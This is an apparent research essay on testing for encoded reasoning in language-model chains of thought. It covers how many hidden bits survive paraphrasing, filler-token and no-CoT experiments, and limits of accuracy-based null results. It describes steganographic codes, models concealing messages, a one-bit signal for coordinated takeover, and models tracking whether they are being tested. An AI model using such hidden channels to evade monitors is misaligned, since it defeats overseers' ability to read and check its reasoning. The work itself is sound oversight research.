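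A commenter worried that Claude 3.5 Sonnet might share a hidden code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and preserve it while rewording. Roger said he would be very surprised by this but agreed that using other models would be better. A paraphraser from an unrelated family is less likely to share such a code. In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), a Qwen model reworded watermarked text from OLMoE and DeepSeek. Detection fell to 34.9% for OLMoE and 57.0% for DeepSeek, while the meaning survived, as measured by a standard similarity score. The unrelated paraphraser therefore removed much of the signal but left a good deal of it. Different models can also settle into the same habits of phrasing, as happened in the repeated-paraphrasing experiment, so agreement among several paraphrasers is better evidence than a result from one.

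The paraphraser also has to actually reword the text. Roger tried the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku but gave up on it because he could rarely get it to paraphrase long text.

To test for a content-level code, an experimenter has to deliberately change the content, for example by replacing one valid check with another or reordering steps that don't depend on each other. If accuracy doesn't drop, that is evidence against a wider range of codes. If it does, the change may have broken a code, or the new check may have been less suited to the problem.

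## How much hidden information could still pass, and how much would matter

Even a good paraphraser may leave part of a code in place. Channel capacity is the number of bits of hidden information that the paraphrased text can still reliably carry to whoever decodes it. One bit can answer a yes-or-no question, four bits can pick out one of 16 equally likely messages, and ten bits can pick out one of 1,024.

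Capacity accounts for decoding errors. If a decoder always reads a one-bit message correctly, the text carries 1 bit. If the decoder is right 80% of the time, the text carries only 0.28 bits, and at 50% it carries nothing, because the decoder does no better than a coin toss.

### The 2023 measurement

Roger and Greenblatt found encoded reasoning hard to train into the models of 2023, so they built codes themselves and measured how much of each one survived rewording:

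1. An encoder answers a question and hides a random message in the answer.
2. A paraphraser rewords the answer.
3. A decoder that knows the hiding method tries to recover the message.
4. Another model judges the quality of the answer before and after rewording, since training would probably eliminate a code that made answers worse.

The tests covered six hiding methods. Two slightly shifted the writer's word probabilities, as watermarks do. In the other four, a model either based some choice in the answer on the message or looked for its own hiding place. The longest messages were 30 bits.

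To turn decoding success into bits, they assumed that the decoder either recovers the whole message or learns nothing about it. If it recovers an n-bit message perfectly with frequency f, the capacity is

C = n − f log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) log₂((2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f))

The n is the uncertainty before decoding. The subtracted terms are the uncertainty that remains afterwards about whether the decoder's guess is right and, if it is wrong, which of the other 2ⁿ − 1 messages was sent. With n = 4 and f = 0.5, these terms are 0.5 × log₂ 2 = 0.5 and 0.5 × log₂ 30 = 2.45, so C is about 1.05 bits. Half of the messages arrive intact, but the text carries only about a quarter of the bits because the decoder can't tell which ones did. A decoder that guesses at random among the 16 messages is right one time in 16, and the formula gives zero for that rate.

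| Messages decoded perfectly | Capacity, 4-bit messages | Capacity, 30-bit messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 16 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 25% | 0.26 | 6.7 |
| 50% | 1.05 | 14 |
| 75% | 2.2 | 22 |
| 100% | 4 | 30 |

For long messages, capacity is close to f × n, where f is the fraction of answers that deliver the message and n is its length in bits. An average of 1.5 bits per answer can therefore mean that one answer in 16 delivers a full 30-bit message and the others deliver nothing, which may be worse for safety than every answer delivering 1.5 bits.

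Roger and Greenblatt used two datasets, with 254 algebra problems and 256 general instructions. GPT-3.5 reworded the answers, most of which the stronger GPT-4 had written. A small Llama 2 model wrote the answers for the watermark methods because those methods needed access to word probabilities. Rewording almost always brought the hidden information below 2 bits per answer. Roger and Greenblatt put the typical answer at about 750 bytes, so 2 bits per answer is roughly 3 bits per kilobyte. GPT-4's algebra answers were longer, averaging 1,120 bytes, and at that length 2 bits per answer is only 1.8 bits per kilobyte.

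The 3-bit figure assumes a paraphraser that filters for relevance to the question and a penalty on answers that look abnormal. Even then, one method that discarded its own suspicious-looking answers got an average of 2 bits through the paraphraser, with a small loss in quality.

For comparison, they estimated that Llama 2's wording of an algebra answer contained about 521 bits of randomness. Two bits is 0.4% of that.

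### Why the figure could be too high or too low

Roger and Greenblatt meant their codes to be stronger than any a model would invent, which would make 3 bits per kilobyte an overestimate. Their encoders and decoders were programs that could run many sequential steps and use secrets shared beforehand, and people can spend hundreds of hours improving such programs. A model would have to invent a code during training and then use it within its forward passes. *StegoBench* (2026), a benchmark of 18 published hiding methods, gives this some support. Fine-tuning taught models the methods that require only local token choices, but it is unclear how many of the more elaborate methods a model could use.

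But a model trained with long reinforcement learning might find irregularities in language that no human designer knows about. The capability gap between writer and paraphraser could also become much larger than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5.

The formula can also undercount, because it counts only fully correct messages. Suppose a decoder gets each bit of a 10-bit message right 80% of the time, independently. It recovers the whole message only 11% of the time, and the formula gives 0.6 bits, although the text carries 2.8. In *STEGOGUARD-LM*, Dimgba and Williams (2026) used a rewriter that prevented full recovery of 103 of 104 messages hidden in word choices, but they warn that this doesn't rule out useful information getting through. Roger and Greenblatt tried two other ways of estimating capacity, one of which counts near misses, and found that their results didn't depend much on the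 choice.

### Later measurements

*Kolmogorov Complexity Bounds for LLM Steganography and a Perplexity-Based Detection Proxy* (Shportko, 2026) applied the same formula to a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4. Each sentence carried one of eight values in its content. A decoder read 95.7% of the values correctly before rewording and 54.8% afterwards, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The paper reports about 39 bits per kilobyte before rewording and 14 after.

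The figure of 14 is probably too high. Shportko describes n as the number of bits attempted per kilobyte but f as the success rate per sentence, and the formula works only if both refer to the same message. Applying the formula to one 3-bit sentence at a time gives 2.6 bits before rewording and 0.74 after, which would lower the 14 to roughly 7. That is still more than double the 2023 figure. But the study was small, it used rewritten excerpts from a novel, and one family of models did the encoding, rewording and decoding.

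Other recent papers measure how much models can hide in text that nobody has reworded. In *The Steganographic Potentials of Language Models* (2025), commercial models hid messages of up to 24 bits with up to 65% accuracy when prompted to, and open models hid 4 bits with up to 60% accuracy after training. If those accuracies count whole messages, the formula gives about 15 bits and 1.5 bits per text. The model in *Language Models can Learn High-Capacity Secure Steganography* (2026) hides random 128-bit secrets at about 1.8 bits per token. At four bytes per token, that is about 450 bits per kilobyte, or 150 times the rate that Roger and Greenblatt found after rewording. Rewording can evidently remove most of the information a text could hide, at least for codes that weren't designed to survive it.

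### Long chains

Reasoning models write far more than a kilobyte. A chain of 10,000 tokens is about 40 kilobytes, so it could carry about 120 hidden bits through a paraphraser at 3 bits per kilobyte, 280 at 7 bits per kilobyte, and 560 at 14.

This scaling is an extrapolation from short answers. Some of Roger and Greenblatt's methods hid the whole message in an answer's opening, so they would carry the same few bits in a text of any length. Others would work better in a longer text, which has more room to repeat a weak signal until the decoder can read it reliably.

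The table shows how much text would be needed to carry different hidden contents at 3 bits per kilobyte. The last row uses about 650 bits per kilobyte, the randomness of Llama 2's algebra answers.

| Hidden content | Bits | Text needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A yes-or-no signal | 1 | 0.3 KB |
| The answer to a four-option question | 2 | 0.7 KB |
| One whole number from 0 to 999 | 10 | 3.3 KB |
| Twenty such numbers | 200 | 67 KB |
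| One kilobyte of ordinary prose | 650 | 220 KB |

A hidden calculation also needs each value in time for the step that uses it. If each step needs the previous result, the model must write about 3.3 kilobytes of text, or some 800 tokens, to pass one hidden three-digit number to the next step. Written openly, the number would take three characters.

This limits one of the critics' explanations for a null result, that the code survived rewording. Suppose a model solves a problem in a 10-kilobyte chain while secretly tracking twenty three-digit numbers, which take about 200 bits to encode. The reworded chain could carry 30 bits at the 2023 rate, or 140 at 14 bits per kilobyte. If those rates hold for the model's code, some of the numbers must have been lost, and accuracy should have fallen if the model needed them all. The same calculation can't rule out a code of one or two bits.

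### What a single bit can do

The loan experiment by Anwar and colleagues shows how much can depend on one bit, the applicant's nationality. Without the code, decisions were right 70% of the time. If acceptances and rejections are equally common, a decision with that accuracy carries 0.12 bits about the correct outcome, and one that is always right carries 1 bit. So less than 0.9 bits of hidden information was enough to raise accuracy by 30 percentage points. When Anwar and colleagues used a more aggressive paraphraser, accuracy fell to between 38% and 74% for the four codes in formatting and phrasing, but was still 95% and 100% for the two carried by meaning.

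Roger and Greenblatt acknowledge that low capacity isn't always enough protection. Several AI systems planning a sudden takeover might need only one bit, as a signal to begin. Low capacity protects better against plans that take a lot of communication. In their example, text carries at most 2 hidden bits per kilobyte, so a system that can read 100 kilobytes at once receives at most 200 hidden bits, too few to explain a complicated way of exploiting bugs in an operating system.

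One proposal for deciding how many bits are acceptable is to train models to carry out the dangerous task while exchanging as few bits as possible in ordinary text. If the models fail even with a million bits, a channel that passes fewer is probably safe for that task. The limit would be different for each task, and there is no useful limit for a signal to begin.

A null result on accuracy can be correct even if the chain of thought carries a hidden signal. For example, a model needs only one bit to keep track of whether someone is testing it. Its mathematics scores don't depend on that bit, and a 40-kilobyte chain has room for it many times over. In *Conceptual Steganography*, whole messages of about 4 to 6 bits survived ordinary rewording in 30% to 99% of cases, depending on the model and task, while answer accuracy stayed within about 1%.

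An accuracy comparison can also miss a hidden bit that is relevant to the problem, like the parity that mattered for only one question in a hundred. A model that loses such a bit could guess it and be right half the time, so the loss need not cut its chance of a correct answer by more than half. If accuracy starts at 80%, it would fall by at most 40 points on the questions where the bit matters, and by at most 0.4 points overall. If 10% of answers flip between correct and incorrect, an experiment would need about 49,000 questions to detect that drop reliably.

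### Bits a decoder can read and bits a model can use

People who find null results reassuring can object that capacity measurements overstate the danger because they use an outside decoder. A program that recovers 120 bits from a finished text shows that the information is there, but not that a model could use it while writing the next step. Anwar and colleagues draw a similar distinction with encryption. An encrypted text may contain as much information about an answer as the original, but a reader with limited computing power can do much less with it.

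In the experiments in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, models wrote ordinary answers while hiding a series of ten values in the formatting. In one condition the prompt supplied the values, and in the other the model had to compute each value from the one before. When given the values, several of the eight leading models tested hid all ten accurately without arousing a monitor's suspicion. When they had to compute the values, they got the first few right, but their accuracy on the rest was no better than chance.

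The researchers think the models worked out the first few values internally and wrote them down, but couldn't read them back to continue the calculation. Reinforcement learning gave the same pattern. A Qwen model learned to hide supplied values almost perfectly within about a hundred training steps. After 760 steps of training on values it had to compute, its accuracy was only 69%, compared with 50% for chance.

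The one clear exception came when the visible task was to try different ways of packing a set of items, which filled the text with arbitrary choices. GPT-5.5 used those choices to track a hidden two-valued state through 24 steps. It gave the right final value 92% of the time, compared with 46% when it had to answer at once. The researchers also trained models on this task and then changed one value in their hidden record. The later values were consistent with the changed one, which is good evidence that the models were reading the record. At one bit per step, GPT-5.5's record held 24 bits, a fifth of what a 40-kilobyte chain could carry at the 2023 rate. The researchers point out that the transcripts of AI agents also contain many arbitrary choices, such as variable names in a program.

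The objection is therefore strongest against long hidden calculations in ordinary prose, where models can store far more information than they can use. It does little to rule out a one-bit signal. A model that has already worked out a value only has to pass it on, like the Qwen model that was given the values and learned the skill in about a hundred training steps.

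## Whether the hidden work is done in activations instead of words

A model that computes a value internally doesn't always need to write it in the text for later use. It may be able to use the value immediately or recompute it when needed. Such latent computation stores nothing in the wording that a paraphraser could destroy.

### Why rewording leaves latent computation intact

Suppose the answer to a question depends on whether some quantity is even, and the model can determine this from the question without writing anything down. A paraphrase test would then go like this:

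1. The model reads the question and works out the parity in its activations. It writes a chain of thought that never mentions parity.
2. The paraphraser rewords the chain but leaves the question alone.
3. The model reads the question and the reworded chain, and computes new activations for every token.
4. Those activations contain the parity again, because it depends only on the question.
5. The model reaches the same answer as before.

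The retraining design also can't detect hidden work done in activations. Both copies start from the same base model, so both can do whatever that model can do in its activations. Reinforcement learning may have taught the original model to do more internally, but if retraining fails to pass this on, both copies will lack the ability and will still score the same as each other.

A model may solve the whole problem before it starts to write. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers a model released in September, gives an extreme example. Astra had to name the official known as the "masked man on the white horse", with instructions to think about anything else in its chain of thought. It wrote about sunlight crossing a wooden desk and a ceramic mug near a window, then gave the right answer. A paraphraser could change those details without affecting the answer.

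Ordinary chains can also have little effect on the answer. Lanham and colleagues cut chains short and asked the model to answer immediately. On their three sets of school science questions, the full chain changed the answer less than 10% of the time, compared with more than 60% for algebra word problems.

A model can also use the tokens in its chain of thought for extra computation, regardless of what the words mean. A comment on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, explains how this works with meaningless tokens. The model computes activations at each token, and the forward passes that produce the answer can use the results. A token's activations can't use information from later tokens, so meaningless tokens don't help if they come before the problem.

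Extra tokens let the model do more calculations in parallel, but not a longer sequence of them. A result from layer 40 at one token can feed only the layers above 40 at later tokens, so the model has to write the result down before the lower layers can use it. Parallel calculation suits checking whether a number is divisible by 7, 11 or 13, because the three checks are independent, but not squaring a number repeatedly, because each step needs the previous result. A paraphrase of about the same length gives the model about the same capacity for parallel calculation.

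Some models, called looped transformers, get more sequential steps by running the same layers several times before producing each token. Raschka, who writes about language-model architectures, describes one called Nanbeige4.2-3B, which sends each token through its 22 layers twice. This gives it the depth of a 44-layer model without extra weights. A looped transformer still repeats its layers when the text is reworded.

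Sheffield and colleagues measure how long a hidden sequence of steps can get. Their measure, opaque serial depth, is the longest series of elementary operations that a model can perform without passing through readable text. For a standard transformer, it is roughly

depth = layers × (4⌈log₂ width⌉ + ⌈log₂ length⌉ + 17)

Here width is the number of values in the activations at each token, length is the number of tokens in the text, and the brackets mean rounding up. A model with 60 layers and a width of 8,192 has a depth of 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160 on a text of 131,072 tokens. Making the text ten times longer raises this by less than 5%, but looping through the layers twice doubles it. If the model fed its activations back into itself for 1,000 steps without writing any text, its depth would be about 5 million.

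### Early tests with filler tokens

An experimenter can test whether a model uses its reasoning tokens for extra computation, regardless of their content, by replacing them with filler tokens, such as rows of dots. In the first such tests, Lanham and colleagues varied the filler length in steps of five tokens, from none up to the length of the longest chain the model had written for the question. Accuracy didn't rise on any of the eight tasks. It fell slightly on two, perhaps because such text was rare in the model's training data.

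In *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, Sachan (2023) found that GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 did not benefit from writing filler like "a b c d e" before answering.

These models might only have lacked the right training. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reports that filler tokens can match the accuracy of written reasoning on certain tasks, but only if the models are specially trained and the problems suit parallel computation. The paper also warns against assuming that larger models would fail because the commercial models of the time did.

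In Roger's 2025 experiment, the copy that learned only to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering did poorly too. But reasoning added more than 50 points on those problems, so a copy that gained a few points from counting would still have done poorly.

### Filler tokens since late 2025

Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, found that newer models do benefit from filler tokens, without any special training. He gave each model a problem followed by a row of numbers counting upwards, and required an immediate answer. He tested generated arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations each, where the numbers ran to 100, and 907 mostly easy competition problems, where they ran to 300.

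| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Arithmetic, filler | Competition, no filler | Competition, filler |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 58.7% | 45.2% | 51.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 44.0% | 52.2% | 37.0% | 44.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36.8% | 42.5% | 35.1% | 38.0% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 8.0% | 9.2% | 12.1% | 12.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.8% | 14.3% | 20.2% | 20.8% |

Dots and meaningless Latin worked nearly as well as numbers, with dots raising Opus 4.5 to 50% on the competition problems. Lanham and colleagues had also used dots, so the difference in results came from the models rather than the filler. Claude 3 Opus, released in 2024, was the earliest model to show a measurable gain, so the ability had existed for well over a year before Greenblatt reported it.

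A reader suggested that the prompt might be responsible, for example by making the model think it should get the problem right. Greenblatt deleted the sentence that explained the filler, and Opus 4.5 still scored 50.4%. When he called the numbers distractors instead, it scored 51.1%. These results don't rule out every effect of the prompt, but they make extra computation the more likely explanation.

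A model that gains nothing from filler may still be able to use extra tokens. Filler lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on arithmetic from 53% to 32%, but repeating the problem ten times raised it to 68%. A null result from one kind of filler is therefore weak evidence that the model can't use extra tokens, for much the same reason that a null result from one paraphraser is weak evidence.

Most of Greenblatt's problems involve arithmetic, so his results are consistent with filler helping only with arithmetic. But he considers mathematics unusually sequential, so filler might help more with other kinds of thinking.

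The gain was still small compared with the gain from written reasoning. With up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning, Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of the competition problems, about 45 points more than when it answered immediately. Filler added about 6 points, an eighth as much. Counting to 300 instead of 100 added only half a point, so a paraphrase 25% longer or shorter than the original, the most Roger allowed, should preserve nearly all of any benefit from having room to compute.

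GPT-6 Astra gains more. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a study from September 2026, gave it 897 competition problems without any written reasoning.

| Numbers counted | Change in accuracy, in points |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | +2.1 |
| 50 | +6.5 |
| 100 | +9.5 |
| 500 | +12.4 |
| 1,000 | +11.6 |

Astra solved 77.1% of the problems with no filler, so written reasoning could add at most 22.9 points. Counting to 500 added 12.4 points, which removed more than half of the remaining errors. On GPQA Diamond, the same filler added 3.7 points. On 106 numerical questions about strategic scheming, filler lowered Astra's score, by 14 points when it counted to 10.

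### How much models can do without writing

Researchers use a no-CoT time horizon to summarize how well a model can work without writing out its reasoning. This is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time when it must answer immediately. The study of Astra estimates a horizon of 3.0 minutes for GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, with a 95% interval from under a minute to about an hour. OpenAI reports in the system card that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested two later models on competition mathematics and estimated horizons of 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.9 minutes for Astra.

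Astra's horizon is hard to pin down because it got nearly everything right on 10 of the 37 benchmarks in the September study. A horizon is the point where success drops to 50%, and the study had too few long tasks to show where that happens. The result depends heavily on how the analysis deals with this:

| Method | Astra's horizon |
| --- | --- |
| 31 short-answer benchmarks, as they are | 2.5 hours |
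| The same, plus ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, all failed | 19 minutes |
| Only benchmarks where accuracy varied between questions | 9 minutes |
| Median of 16 benchmarks analyzed separately | 2 to 3 minutes |
| UK AISI, competition mathematics | 31 minutes |

A commenter asked what justified the imaginary failures. The reply was that Astra already fails many short puzzles, such as sudoku, so it would surely fail some tasks that take a person days. The estimate ranged from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours, depending on the number and length of the imaginary tasks. Leaving out the benchmarks Astra had nearly mastered avoids inventing data but probably makes the horizon too short, because Astra does best on those tasks.

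The study estimates a range of 8 minutes to an hour, with 15 to 40 minutes most likely. *Think Fast*, an earlier paper that used the same tasks, predicted that models would reach 30 minutes only by the end of the decade.

A half-hour horizon doesn't mean that Astra can reliably do half an hour of any kind of thinking. With the imaginary tasks included, the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time is only about a minute and a half. UK AISI also warned that its figure might be too high, because Astra could have seen some of the problems in training.

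New questions reduce that concern. Subramani, in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, wrote 24 prompts, most of which require several facts in sequence, and asked Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol for one-word answers. OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens for any of the 540 answers from each model. In one group of questions, the model had to identify a city, find the inventor whose name its airport bears, count the letters in the inventor's surname, and name the chemical element with that atomic number. Subramani made the city progressively harder to identify:

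| How the question describes the city | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belgrade, by name | 100% | 30% |
| The farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Albert Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Subramani concludes that Astra can do about four or five steps when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for Sol. A person who knew the facts could answer in under two minutes, so Astra's limit on this kind of problem is far below half an hour.

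Astra is much better than GPT-5.5 at latent computation, but about the same at encoding. In the September study, Astra scored 92% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract visual puzzles, while GPT-5.5 scored 28%. Astra scored 75% at writing hidden messages and GPT-5.5 scored 74%, and both scored 92% at reading them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports no evidence that Astra conceals reasoning inside ordinary text. A paraphrase test might therefore give the same null result for both models, even though Astra can do far more without writing.

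Better base models are one possible source of these gains. A base model's perplexity measures how badly it predicts the next token of a text, so lower is better. The model predicts each token without first writing any reasoning, so perplexity is a kind of no-CoT score averaged over many kinds of text. If a textbook prints the result of a long multiplication without the working, the model can predict the digits well only by doing the multiplication in its activations. Lower perplexity should therefore tend to go with longer no-CoT horizons. The link is loose because most tokens need no such calculation and later training can change what the finished model computes before it writes.

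### The dispute over Astra's architecture

OpenAI states in the system card that Astra can do a "greatly expanded" range of tasks without a chain of thought. These include tasks that require an immediate numerical answer, where the model can't move its reasoning into the visible answer or its tool calls. OpenAI also found that Astra tends to write shorter chains and leaves more of them empty or nearly empty.

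In the system card, OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that architectural changes don't explain why Astra has become better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought. That statement doesn't cover how much the model can do without text. The card adds that the two abilities rose together, but it doesn't identify what caused either.

According to Raschka, *The Information* reported that Astra uses a new technique that obscures some or all of its reasoning, and many people took this to mean that Astra is a looped transformer. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) cites a report by the news site Semafor that Astra seems to do less of its reasoning in visible text. Semafor's claim is about Astra's behavior and doesn't depend on whether the model loops.

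Raschka thinks people overstate the importance of looping, which means reusing layers. Looping adds computation before each token, as ordinary layers do, and doesn't by itself suppress a visible chain of thought. A looped model may need to write fewer steps, but so may a larger model without loops. Nanbeige's developers found that two passes through the layers gave the best trade-off and that further passes brought almost no gain.

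Subramani suspects that looping matters more than this, even if it at most doubles the depth. A model may store a fact in its early layers but not work out that it needs the fact until its later layers, when it is too late to look it up. A second pass gives it another chance. The model also carries all of its activations into that pass, and these hold far more information than one written token. Subramani reports that OpenAI attributes the improvement to greater intelligence, but objects that this doesn't explain how the model fits more steps into its activations.

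Doubling the depth would fit the rise from two or three steps to four or five. But better training could also teach a model to use its existing layers more efficiently. Sheffield and colleagues say the cause is unclear and claim only that the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor.

The dispute makes little difference to the paraphrase test. Whether Astra loops or makes better use of ordinary layers, it does the extra work before it writes each token, so rewording the text leaves that work intact. The cause matters more for predicting later models, because developers could add loops much faster than they have been adding layers. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that even doubling depth through looping would equal years of growth in ordinary models.

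### What a null result adds to more direct tests

No-CoT accuracy most directly measures how much a model can do in its activations, including anything it gains from looping. It also limits how far accuracy could fall if a paraphrase made the chain of thought useless. But the questions have to be unfamiliar. Greenblatt found that Claude Opus 4.5 immediately solved 80–90% of the problems in several well-known mathematics collections, regardless of difficulty, which suggests that it had memorized many of the answers.

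A low no-CoT score doesn't rule out hidden work within a longer chain. The model might take a short hidden step, write an innocent-looking sentence that contains the result, then take another hidden step from there. OpenAI saw something similar on questions about a patient's opinion. Changes the experimenters made to the prompt influenced Astra's answers, but the reasons in its chain looked independent of those changes. A paraphraser would have preserved those reasons.

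Experimenters can look for hidden steps directly with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read some property, such as the parity of a quantity, from a model's activations. If a probe can read the final answer before the model writes its first step, the model may not have needed the chain to find that answer.

*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu et al., 2026) examines whether activations contain a plan for the whole chain or only support the next step. It finds that on simpler tasks, early activations may contain rough information about the final answer, which seems to come from shortcuts rather than a precise plan. Even if a probe finds information in the activations, that doesn't prove the model uses it. Showing that requires changing the activations and checking whether the answer changes.

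No-CoT accuracy and filler tests can't distinguish plain reasoning from reasoning in code, since both would appear as a benefit of writing. A paraphrase test can help with this, but only for the part of the benefit that depends on what the model writes. The competition problems give a rough idea of how large that part is:

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answering immediately | 45.2% | 77.1% |
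| Answering after filler | 51.0% | 89.5% |
| Answering after written reasoning | 90.6% | At most 100% |
| Benefit that filler didn't supply | 39.6 points | At most 10.5 points |

Something in Opus 4.5's text supplies about 40 points, and a null result from a good paraphraser would show that little of this comes from a surface code. For Astra, the same result would apply to at most 10.5 points, because the model can get the rest without writing anything meaningful. Both figures may be too high, since a model might use its own words as room for computation in activations more effectively than it uses rows of numbers.

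Anthropic's safety argument for Claude Opus 4.6 is that any thinking the model doesn't write legibly has to fit within its forward passes. This argument needs evidence from both paraphrase tests and no-CoT tests. A paraphrase test helps to show that the text hides no further thinking. Only a no-CoT test can show how severe the forward-pass limit is, and a horizon of 30 minutes is a much weaker limit than one of 3 minutes.

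Even Astra still seems to need to write out its reasoning for longer work. OpenAI gave it mathematics problems that it normally took 1,000 to 32,000 tokens to solve, and asked it to solve them secretly during a programming task and hide the numerical answers in its code. Astra could solve some of them, but a monitor that read both its reasoning and its actions caught it every time.

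## Whether the task left room for accuracy to fall

If a model can solve a question in its activations, it doesn't need its chain of thought, and rewording the chain is unlikely to make it answer wrongly. Across a whole task, a paraphrase that destroyed everything useful in the chains would leave the model about as accurate as if it had written nothing, so accuracy would fall by roughly the CoT uplift and no further. On a task with no uplift, the test gives a null result regardless of what information the wording carries.

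The limit is approximate, because misleading text can hurt accuracy more than no text. Lanham and colleagues inserted a mistake into the chain for the television problem, changing 24% to 20%. The model then calculated 6%, which wasn't one of the options, and chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%. A faithful paraphrase shouldn't introduce errors like this, but a careless one could push accuracy below the no-CoT level.

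### How much room the 2023 experiment had

Written reasoning helped on seven of Lanham and colleagues' eight tasks, but usually not by much.

| Task | Accuracy without CoT | Accuracy with CoT | Uplift in points | A 1-point fall as a share of the uplift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 15.3 | 7% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 59% | 63% | 4.4 | 23% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68% | 71% | 3.8 | 27% |
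| OpenBookQA (science) | 82% | 84% | 2.7 | 37% |
| ARC Challenge (science) | 88% | 90% | 2.3 | 44% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 1.0 | 98% |
| ARC Easy (science) | 96% | 96% | 0.8 | 130% |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 71% | 66% | −4.7 | No uplift to lose |

Only AQuA could have shown a large drop. The uplift averaged 3.2 points over the eight tasks. Lanham and colleagues plot the paraphrase results as curves that lie close together, which makes a 2-point gap hard to see. But 2 points would be more than half of the uplift on five of the tasks. We can therefore learn something about algebra from the experiment, but very little about the other seven tasks.

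On HellaSwag, a paraphrase that made the chain useless might have raised accuracy from 66% back toward 71%. Written reasoning lowers accuracy on other benchmarks too. *The Curse of CoT* (2025) reports nine, all requiring the model to infer a pattern from examples, where direct answers beat written reasoning by an average of 5.1 points. An experimenter who looks only for falls in accuracy could miss a lost code on any of these benchmarks.

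Written reasoning can also change many answers even when uplift is small, because uplift reflects only the difference between the number of answers corrected and the number spoiled. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, gave 800 ARC Challenge questions to a small Qwen model, which scored 90.5% with and without written reasoning. The reasoning corrected 39 answers and spoiled 39 others. If rewording made those chains useless and the model went back to its direct answers, 78 results would change but accuracy would stay at 90.5%.

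LogiQA may be a similar case. Its uplift was only 1 point, but when Lanham and colleagues cut the chains short, the answers changed more often than on any other task except AQuA. On tasks like this, experimenters need to count changed answers as well as measure accuracy.

### The fall as a share of the uplift

A paraphrase test should report the fall in accuracy divided by the CoT uplift:

Share of uplift lost = (accuracy with original chains − accuracy with reworded chains) / (accuracy with original chains − no-CoT accuracy)

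A 1-point fall in accuracy is a reassuring 2% of a 50-point uplift, but half of a 2-point uplift, which is alarming if the fall is real.

For Roger's experiment, the ratio is below 3%, before any allowance for parts of a code that survived rewording.

The ratio is unstable when the uplift is close to zero and isn't useful when the uplift is negative. Experimenters should therefore publish the fall in accuracy and the uplift alongside the ratio, each with an interval.

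Liu and colleagues pair their paraphrase score with a second score, necessity, which serves the same purpose as the uplift. It has the same form as the paraphrase score, but compares the probability of the answer after the original chain with its probability when the model writes no chain. They expect encoded reasoning to produce high necessity and a negative paraphrase score. For post-hoc reasoning, where necessity is near zero, they make no prediction about the paraphrase score. A null result is therefore also uninformative under this scheme if the model didn't need the chain.

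### Measuring accuracy without written reasoning

The denominator depends on how the experimenter gets the direct answers. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, reviewed 20 published comparisons and found that in 16 of them, nothing stopped the model from reasoning in writing anyway, as many models do. When Ariel and colleagues asked 29 open-weight models for only the final answer, the models answered at length about a third of the time.

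They compared these requested answers with forced ones, where they wrote the start of the answer and let the model add at most 16 tokens. The most accurate model they tested, Qwen4-Max with its reasoning mode off, had an uplift on competition mathematics of 2.7 points over requested answers and 16.0 points over forced ones. A 1-point fall after rewording would be 37% of the first uplift and 6% of the second.

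The forced figure suits a paraphrase test better because the experimenter wants to know how far accuracy could fall if the text were useless, and a requested answer may itself contain useful text. Forced accuracy was also much more stable. Across six wordings of the request on grade-school mathematics, it stayed between 22.8% and 25.1%, while requested accuracy varied with how much reasoning the model included anyway.

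Forcing may itself hurt performance, because the model has to continue an answer that someone else began. Ariel and colleagues found one model whose answers changed unusually under forcing. If forcing lowers accuracy for reasons unrelated to reasoning, it inflates the uplift and makes a fall look less important than it is.

They also point out that the flagship models of three leading developers no longer accept requests with reasoning switched off. An outside experimenter who can't start the model's answer for it may be unable to measure uplift reliably for the models that matter most.

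### When the model makes up for what it lost

Even on a task with a large uplift, accuracy may not fall when rewording removes a code, because the model can replace what was lost. This is a particular problem for partial rewording, where the model writes the rest of the chain itself. It can recalculate a lost value in plain text, work it out in its activations, or store it in the wording of the new text, which the paraphraser never touches.

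*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* tests how well models recover from damaged reasoning. The researchers altered the chains of nine open-weight reasoning models at five different points and had each model continue its own chain eight times. Some of the damage was severe, including random characters that made a step unreadable, a paragraph from Wikipedia, and an invented mathematical fact. Most models still reached the right answer in nearly every case. A model that can recover from a false fact can probably also recover from losing a hidden bit.

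Their main score may make recovery look better than it was, because it counts a problem as solved if at least five of the eight continuations are correct. If an intervention cut each continuation's chance of being correct from 100% to 90% on every problem, this score would fall only to 99.5%.

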